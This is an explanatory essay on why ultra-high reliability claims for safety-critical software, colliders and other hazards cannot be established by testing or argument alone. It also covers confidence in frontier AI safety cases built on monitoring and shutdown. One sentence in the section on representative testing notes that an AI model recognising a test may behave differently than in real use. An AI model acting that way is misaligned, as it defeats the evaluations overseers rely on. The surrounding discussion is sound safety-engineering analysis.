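Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is quite this ignorant, and the result depends on how one represents ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on low rates. In the same calculation, it gives a 71% chance of surviving another t hours and cuts the testing needed from a billion hours to about 330 million, which is still more than any developer can run.

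They then looked at assessors with definite beliefs. The system is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure. In one solution, assessors who give it a 50% chance after the test already gave it 46% before. In another, they started at 49.9%. Anyone who accepts such a claim after modest testing had in effect accepted it beforehand, so the case for it has to rest on whatever justified that earlier belief.

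Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion without Bayesian methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered life testing, in which engineers run several copies of a system until a set number have failed. They required a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce one failure. They note that budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies of such expensive equipment. One failure would also not be enough to tell a system that meets the requirement from one ten times worse. To do that with small chances of error in either direction, the engineers would have to wait for three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

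### Faster and simulated tests

Tests can be run faster than real time, but Butler and Finelli show that the time saved depends on how often the system has to act. The expected times to first failure below are for the same 10-hour requirement and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
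| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A reactor's shutdown system, which has to act perhaps once a year, is therefore a far better candidate for testing before deployment than a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli warn that even the table's lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computing on each input and someone has to check each answer.

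Computers have become much cheaper since then, and developers can now run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, accept that this has eased the shortage of test hours. The remaining doubt is about the test harness, which is the equipment and software that feed the system its inputs, and the oracle, which judges the responses. For example, a simulator might reproduce every road situation except one, which real cars meet once in 50 million miles and which always kills somebody. That situation alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, and a trillion simulated miles would not reveal it.

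All such testing also depends on drawing test cases in the proportions that real use will produce. Littlewood notes that nobody can calculate how reliable a program will be in one environment from tests in another. Real use is harder to predict for new technology, since people may use it in unexpected ways. An AI model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in real use.

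Simulation is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human average, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. At that crash rate, a few thousand miles are enough to show that a system is unsafe. If the system had crashed a thousand times less often, the same testing would have shown almost nothing about whether it was safe.

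### Extrapolating from the faults already fixed

Developers usually fix each fault they find in testing and then carry on testing, and the gaps between failures lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the program is now. Littlewood and Strigini think that such models often give accurate predictions for modest reliability targets, but their data show how quickly the returns from testing diminish. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing, one command and control system had an estimated average of 289 seconds to its next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

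Some software faults cause failures far more often than others, and testing finds those first. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have shown up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these takes a great deal of time and barely improves reliability, and thousands like it may remain.

Butler and Finelli extended such a curve to the level that aircraft need. The failure probability of their experimental program had fallen to about 8 in 10,000 per input after its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

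The most recent fix may also have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and growth models mostly assume that fixes work or average out the bad ones. For safety-critical software, Littlewood takes the cautious approach of treating the program after each fix as a new program and counting only the running time since then. Under the failure-free rule, the count therefore restarts at zero after each fix.

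### Several versions at once

Redundancy would solve this problem if failures were independent, but shared causes and difficult inputs undermine that assumption, as they did for the two shutdown channels. Butler and Finelli add that testing could not establish independence even if it held.

In one hypothetical example, three versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, independently of the others, and the system handles one input a second, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

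If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures really occur once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has about a 92% chance of showing none. The engineers would probably conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Detecting the difference would take roughly as much testing as demonstrating the system's reliability directly, which is what they were trying to avoid.

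Experiments on less reliable programs produce joint failures that can be counted. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. According to Littlewood, having several versions still helps, but nobody knows by how much in a particular case. Such an experiment can disprove independence for unreliable programs, but it cannot prove it for very reliable ones.

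### Proof and good practice

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, which no amount of testing can do. But the specification may not match the real world, and the proof may contain a mistake. A flawed proof, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, gives no information about the failure rate. Engineers can allow for a poor model of an ordinary structure by making the beams thicker, but software has no obvious equivalent.

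In 2000, Littlewood also saw strict limits on the size of program that automated tools could handle. The tools have improved since, but in 2011 he and Strigini complained that nobody counted how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Such a count would let assessors quantify their trust in a proof. A proof best supports the belief that a program has no relevant faults, which is why Littlewood and Rushby want one for the simple channel of a two-channel system.

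Many standards rely instead on good development practice, prescribing more careful methods for more critical software. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178B, states that methods for estimating the probability of software errors are not trustworthy enough, and it sets no numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove the software achieved it, certifying the software by another, insufficient method. Some readers called this summary a caricature.

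A development method's past successes are limited evidence that its next product will meet an ultra-high requirement. If the method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the assessors started with no opinion of it, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes in a row. A success here means that the product actually met its requirement, which a company could know only after very long use. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient.

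### Putting the evidence together

A real safety case has several of these at once, and together they support only slightly more than any one alone. For example, before any testing, the new product from the company with ten successes has a 91.7% chance of being as reliable as required. If a bad product would fail about once in 10,000 hours, then 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raises that chance to 92.4%. If a bad product would fail only once in a million hours, which is still a thousand times too often for an aircraft, the same test changes the chance by almost nothing.

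For example, the experts who assessed Sizewell B's primary protection system had evidence about how the software was produced, extensive testing and the largest static analysis of its kind yet attempted, although the analysis could not handle some of the more complex code. The tests before licensing were not statistically representative of real demands, so the failure-free rule did not apply to them. According to Littlewood, the original requirement was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and the experts agreed that the evidence did not support it. They accepted 1 in 1,000, which turned out to be enough once engineers had re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, because its other protections made up the difference. A few thousand realistic tests could have supported the same figure.

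### Twenty years on

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message was still valid. They were disappointed that industry had recorded so little about which methods worked, and that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in showing that systems met them. The EPR's protection system needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's whole protection system.

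They also wrote that they had set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone can support with evidence, although others had cited them as putting it at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget, so it differs between a shutdown system with a few lines of code and air traffic control. They also rejected the use of their argument to defend certification without numbers. If the evidence falls short, they wrote, society can refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence or openly set a lower requirement for its early life. They regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the evidence.

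### But airliners did it

Airliners are the strongest objection to these limits on what testing can show. Computers fly them, and catastrophic failures have been extremely rare, even though developers could not have tested those computers for billions of hours. Littlewood agrees that the service records of recent civil aircraft bore out the claims made for them beforehand, but he distinguishes achieving a failure rate from knowing about it in advance. The limits apply to what people can justify before service.

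Before an airliner entered service, its manufacturers and regulators had component tests, analyses of how failures combine, a design based on earlier aircraft and the judgement of experienced engineers. When each new model changes a few parts of a trusted one and flies long enough to build up a record, confidence can grow from a modest start. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as good practice, although strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to a weaker part, and the effects of changes to complex software are even harder to predict. A radically new system has no earlier models to provide this kind of evidence.

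Expert judgement has also failed. Littlewood cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers he considers no less competent than those who built successful systems. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People who knew only about the successes would overrate the judgement behind them.

Service showed that the aircraft were safe enough overall, but it did not confirm every number in their safety cases. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew its 90 million total hours without a particular catastrophic failure, the failure-free rule would support a rate of about 1 in 20 million per hour at 99% confidence, which is fifty times the certification figure.

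Driverless cars have now covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they did so after deployment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, about 3 instead of an expected 58. These figures do not complete the RAND test, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and adding up the miles assumes that no software update made the cars worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an outside study by an insurance institute, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

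That is strong evidence that the cars are safer than people on the streets where they operate, but nobody had it when the first passengers got in. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that there was no proven, practical way to determine the safety of such cars before widespread use. She proposed allowing a small number on the road first, and more once those had proved safe. That approach suits hazards that kill a few people at a time, but not those that could kill thousands in the first accident.

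## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Without a record of safe use, a safety case must rest mostly on analysis, and the resulting probability is right only if the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out in *Probing the Improbable* how much this matters when the probability is tiny and the stakes are very high.

### Splitting the probability

Suppose that a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is then P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The people at risk want to know P(X), and a standard rule of probability connects the two:

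P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues add two premises to this rule. The first is that the chance of a flaw, P(not A), is far larger than one in a billion, because among a billion arguments that all look sound, many will have a flaw nobody has spotted. The second is that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe is probably more likely than one in a billion, because the reason for believing so low a figure no longer holds.

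Suppose the argument looks very solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Refining the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible has the same problem, because it sets P(X | A) to zero but leaves the second half unchanged.

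Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the estimated chance of an event is 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference. Analysts can allow for an error in one part of an argument, but they cannot rule out every flaw this way, because the allowance becomes another part that may also be wrong.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an analyst starts from a theory of gravity, builds a model of the relevant bodies with their positions, speeds and masses, and then calculates. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth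 was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within, and checking his calculations would not have revealed the mistake.

The evidence on how often such errors occur is indirect. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

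None of these figures comes from safety cases, which usually get far more checking than a journal article. But journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody has noticed. The true rate of flawed safety arguments could be well above or below 1 in 1,000. Unless a flaw would leave the catastrophe almost as unlikely as before, the rate would have to be tens of thousands of times lower than 1 in 1,000 before a figure of one in a billion could be accepted as it stands.

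### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7.

The designers assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes would react, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The other, lithium-7, made up most of the lithium, and it reacted too. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy.

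The range of 4 to 8 megatons covered only uncertainty within the model. The designers could have varied every quantity in their equations without learning about a reaction that the equations omitted. Their chance of exceeding 8 megatons was therefore at least the chance that they had missed something that would push the yield above that figure. One failure doesn't show how often yield estimates were wrong, but it does show that experts in a hard science can make such an error when they know that the stakes are high.

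Fallout from the Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, and it contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, conclude that the high yield was not in itself the cause of the fallout on inhabited islands. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so it is important to examine their evidence. They compare Bravo with Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series. Union's cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread almost as widely as Bravo's, so a Bravo of the predicted size would still have dropped fallout on the islands of Rongelap and Rongerik.

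The planners had a separate argument about fallout. Before each test they used the winds to mark out a sector, extending 500 miles from the bomb, where harmful fallout might land, and this sector could not include inhabited islands. After Bravo, fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours. The fallout argument had also failed, and it would have failed even with a correct estimate of the yield.

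### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was designed to collide protons at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). In some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity is so strong at tiny distances that such collisions could create microscopic black holes. Some people feared that one might sink into the Earth and consume it. Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered this fear in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* with a series of arguments, each assuming that the previous one has failed.

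Giddings and Mangano first argue that such a black hole would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, because Stephen Hawking showed that black holes evaporate. Quantum mechanics also lets any object decay unless a conservation law protects it, and no known law would protect these black holes. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless suppose next that the black holes are stable.

The next argument relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that have struck the Earth for billions of years, some in collisions of more than 100 TeV. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should already have been destroyed. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Ordinary matter would slow an electrically charged black hole. The Earth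 can stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and the Sun can stop heavier ones, so the survival of both rules out a danger from charged black holes. A neutral black hole would hit something only about once on its way through the Earth and keep going.

To be dangerous, a black hole would have to be both stable and neutral. Most would start with a charge and would have to lose it through a quantum process closely related to the one that makes black holes evaporate. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge this way but do not evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, and the black holes would stay charged.

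The last argument holds even if stable, neutral black holes exist. It relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Giddings and Mangano assume the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusual form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars known to be a billion years old or more. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them.

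They conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and give no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure must assume that the physics is right. If the argument had a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw, and a flaw carried a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

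### An earlier collider and its flawed report

One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, was that it might create a lump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists estimated the yearly risk at less than 2 in a billion, partly from the rate at which stars explode. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how confidence in an AI safety case similarly falls as doubts about its parts add up.

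Critics did find problems. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicists Francesco Calogero and Adrian Kent published objections after press interest had faded. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a gap in the reasoning from cosmic rays. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if most planets were destroyed, any observers would live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year.

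Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the second half of the formula would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. They assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, which they considered generous. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for a figure that low. They concluded that the existing report should not be the final word.

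Their calculation treats the argument as a single block, either sound or flawed, although they praise Giddings and Mangano for building it in layers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the black holes do not evaporate, a 1 in 10 chance that they would then lose their charge anyway, and a 1 in 100 chance that the reasoning about stars is wrong as well. The probability that all three arguments fail is then one in a million. The limit of 1,000 expected deaths would be met as long as the chance of disaster in that case was below 15%, which is much easier to defend. But if the limit were a single expected death, the chance would have to be below 0.015%, which would again be hard to defend.

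### A worst-case bound

Engineers meet the same problem with less extreme numbers. Assessors at Sizewell B seem at one stage to have reasoned that, because they were fairly confident the protection software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, they could make the weaker claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 and treat it as certain. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked when this reasoning is valid.

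They separate uncertainty about what the system will do on the next demand, which the probability of failure on demand expresses, from the assessors' uncertainty about that probability. Suppose that the assessors have confidence 1 − x that the probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts all of their confidence on exactly y and all of their doubt on a system that fails every time. The expected chance of failure on the next demand is then

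y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(X | not A) set to 1. Bishop and colleagues call the result conservative because the true expected value cannot be higher if the assessors' stated confidence is right. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives the following.

| Confidence in the claim | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
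| 90% | About 1 in 10 |
| 99% | About 1 in 99 |
| 99.9% | About 1 in 909 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | About 1 in 5,000 |

To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, the assessors therefore need 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000. However strong the claim, the bound can never be lower than the doubt, x. With 99% confidence in a claim of one in a billion, the assessors can support no better than 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too conservative to be much use in practice when it rests on prior beliefs alone.

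### A flight on a new airliner

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing, applied this reasoning to new aircraft. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, as their manufacturers claimed, and that the other 10% turn out much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type, who can't tell which kind it is, accepts a risk of up to

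0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the bad tenth.

The figures are illustrative, and the second is far too high for real airliners. A type that crashed on 1 flight in 100 would probably crash within its first few hundred flights, and fewer than a tenth of new types have done so. Milder failures have happened. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case of a safety claim that proved wrong in operation. The size of the correction depends on how often the bad types crash.

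| Accident rate of the bad tenth | Risk on a new type | Multiple of the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 flights | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 99,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 920,000 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 5 million | 2 |

A regulator using this method would need to know how often certified types had fallen short in the past, and by how much. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calls for companies and regulators to collect that history.

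According to the slides for the 2024 paper, regulators may treat an accepted claim as simply true because doing so is simpler and nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". People will also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy about being unsure of the probability itself.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A system that has passed one realistic test can't fail on every demand, so it is usually absurd to assume that a system will always fail if its safety case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini replace this assumed failure probability of 1 with the highest one that the assessors find believable. If the assessors are 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 100,000. That is a thousand times lower than the 1 in 100 above, but still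 10,000 times higher than the claimed one in a billion.

The second figure needs evidence of its own, which Strigini calls a backup claim. He thinks regulators are right to want this evidence, even though it would be redundant if the main claim were certainly true. In the invented reactor, the main claim was that two shutdown channels together fail on 1 demand in 10 million. If the assessors are 99% sure of this, and certain that channel A alone fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 99,000. But suppose they are only 99% sure of the backup claim when the main claim is false, and can say nothing about the failure rate if both are false. Then there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are false, and the bound rises to about 1 in 9,100. A backup claim should therefore be much easier to believe than the main one, which usually means it has to be modest.

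### When a flawed argument reaches the right answer

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. After Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the RHIC reasoning, their corrected figure was lower than the earlier estimate of the danger from strange matter. This is consistent with the formula, because P(X | not A) can be small. Counts of published errors therefore exaggerate the problem, since many errors do not change the conclusion.

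P(X | not A) is roughly the probability a careful person would give X if nobody had made the argument, and it depends on the hazard. A reactor that fails to shut down can cause a disaster in a known way, so a flaw in its safety case is alarming. A collider could cause one only if several pieces of speculative physics were true. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and Ord and colleagues answer critics who say their reasoning would forbid everything by pointing out that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

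In general, the added uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it, as critics might also point out. But when a report's figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

Neither the chance of a flaw nor the chance of disaster given a flaw can be measured well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the choices. The conclusion also holds despite large errors in the inputs. If both chances were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the second half of the formula would be 1 in 100 million, still ten times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own paper is wrong. If there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

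### Adding independent arguments

Ord and colleagues argue that analysts can reduce the doubt about an argument by adding a second, independent one. They are answering the objection that the method gives analysts nothing to aim for, since no argument is free of doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with the two shutdown channels, a shared cause would make that figure far too low, and analysts who trained together and read the same papers are likely to share some mistakes.

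Ord and colleagues consider independent recalculation the most effective way to remove many of these errors. The collider argument has had some independent recalculation. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) examined the safety of a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. They used an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would capture, considered new ways black holes might form in space, and ruled out the production of stable charged ones. They too relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, so their work is a better check on the calculations than on the theory behind them.

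## Measuring confidence in an argument

Calculating the worst-case bound on a system's failure rate requires a figure for the assessors' confidence in a claim. Confidence is a judgement about evidence and reasoning, so it cannot be measured the way an engineer measures how often a valve sticks. Safety engineers disagree about how to form that judgement and whether to put a number on it.

Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability stated within it, but developers can trade one against the other, as Barrett and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The claim that an AI model poses no cyber risk is strong and hard to believe, while the weaker claim that it has at most a 1% chance of causing more than a stated amount of damage may warrant more confidence.

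### Four assessments of one case

Assurance 2.0, the method behind the side claims and defeaters in the shutdown argument, assesses confidence in four ways. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put logical soundness first. Assessors check that each claim follows from its subclaims and side claim, and that the evidence is good enough to treat the lowest claims as true. The check is pass or fail, and a case that fails goes back to its authors.

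The assessors also look for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) presents this search as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, since a flaw in the argument for safety does not show that the system is dangerous.

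The assessors judge the residual risk from each remaining doubt. A doubt that could lead to serious harm by itself needs more work. Minor doubts may remain if there are few of them. For example, when a tool that checks code cannot decide whether a passage is safe, a human reviewer has to decide and may make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such cases might be acceptable but not a hundred.

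Assessors may express their confidence in a case as a probability, but only as a last step, after the case has passed the logical check.

### Can confidence be indefeasible?

The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, a term from the theory of knowledge. Assessors have it when they have answered every credible objection so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. It falls short of certainty, since sensors may still fail at random and some doubts may remain, as long as the assessors have identified them and judged them harmless. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the RHIC argument would be acceptable by this standard, because correcting it left the decision unchanged.

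Assessors can meet this standard in good faith and still be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo would probably have said that they had dealt with every credible doubt, but they had left out the lithium-7 reaction. The standard depends on assessors being confident that nothing is missing, and they can be just as confident when something is. Hazard lists have the same problem, because Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a list as complete on evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, and such a team could still miss a hazard.

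Indefeasibility is more useful as a stopping rule than as a measure of confidence. Developers who follow it keep working as long as anyone can name a doubt that might change the decision, which is better than stopping when the money runs out.

The method also assumes near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote it for conventional systems such as flight controls and left AI to other papers. Barrett and colleagues had difficulty applying it to an AI developer's case about cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model in advance for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the case relied on monitoring after release. But monitoring might miss a new attack, and the method requires someone to assess the risk of that doubt, which would mean estimating the harm from an attack that nobody can describe.

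### What a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose that a system passes its tests. The result supports the claim that the system is correct only if an incorrect system would have been less likely to pass. During the Second World War, the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing measured the weight of evidence E for a claim C as

log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]

A ratio of 1 gives a weight of zero, which means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim. To update their belief in the claim, the assessors multiply their prior odds by the ratio.

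Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through an example with numbers that they say are "plucked from the air". The assessors start 98.5% sure that the software is correct, which is odds of about 66 to 1. Correct software would pass the tests 98.5% of the time, and incorrect software 33% of the time. A pass is therefore about 3 times as likely if the software is correct, so it raises the odds to about 197 to 1, or 99.5%. As in Littlewood and Strigini's calculations, the assessors had most of their confidence before the tests. Even after a failed test, the software would still have a 59% chance of being correct.

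The main weakness is the test oracle. If the assessors first require a specification that engineers can readily test against, the oracle is likely to be better. Incorrect software then passes only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. A pass leaves the assessors 99.85% sure, which reduces their doubt by a factor of more than three without any additional tests.

More evidence of the same kind adds little to confidence in a claim. Software that has passed a thousand tests will probably pass the next thousand of the same kind whether or not it is correct. The best second piece of evidence is one that, given the first, would be unlikely if the claim were false. After many tests, analysing the code usually provides better evidence than running more of them.

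Assessors also have to separate what the evidence measures from what they want to know. Bloomfield and Rushby give a wartime example in which American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The count covered only aircraft that had survived, so the low figure for engines suggested that aircraft hit there had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had fewer holes, rather than on the fuselage.

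The method does not specify how much weight is enough. In an example from its developers, an expert moves from neutral to confident, scored as 50% and 90%. This gives 0.26 on a related measure, log(0.9/0.5), which they call lukewarm. Barrett and colleagues found no threshold in the method and concluded that practitioners have to set their own for each system.

### The product and the sum

Assessors who have a confidence figure for each part of an argument need a way to combine them. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two, and Barrett and colleagues tried both on a small piece of the cyberattack case. The developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

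- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims depends on its evidence and on a side claim, for example that a drill was realistic. The last side claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. The argument needs all seven parts.

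The product method multiplies the seven confidences. The sum method adds up the seven doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. If every part has the same confidence p, an overall confidence of 95% requires

- product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- sum: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Either way, the assessors have to be about 99.3% sure of every part. If they were 95% sure of each, the product would give 70% and the sum 65%. A case with 70 parts would need 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same 95%. Even 95% is low for a catastrophic hazard, since it leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the claim is false.

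Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on such claims. Predicting whether a company would take a profitable model offline within a day means predicting how its executives would behave under pressure. They assign illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% to the three subclaims. The product is about 22%, before counting the last side claim. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum method gives zero.

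The product method assumes that the parts are independent, so that learning one is false would not change the assessors' view of the others. This is doubtful here, since monitoring, updating and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget. The sum method does not need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one part is false never exceeds the sum of each part's chance of being false, however the parts are related.

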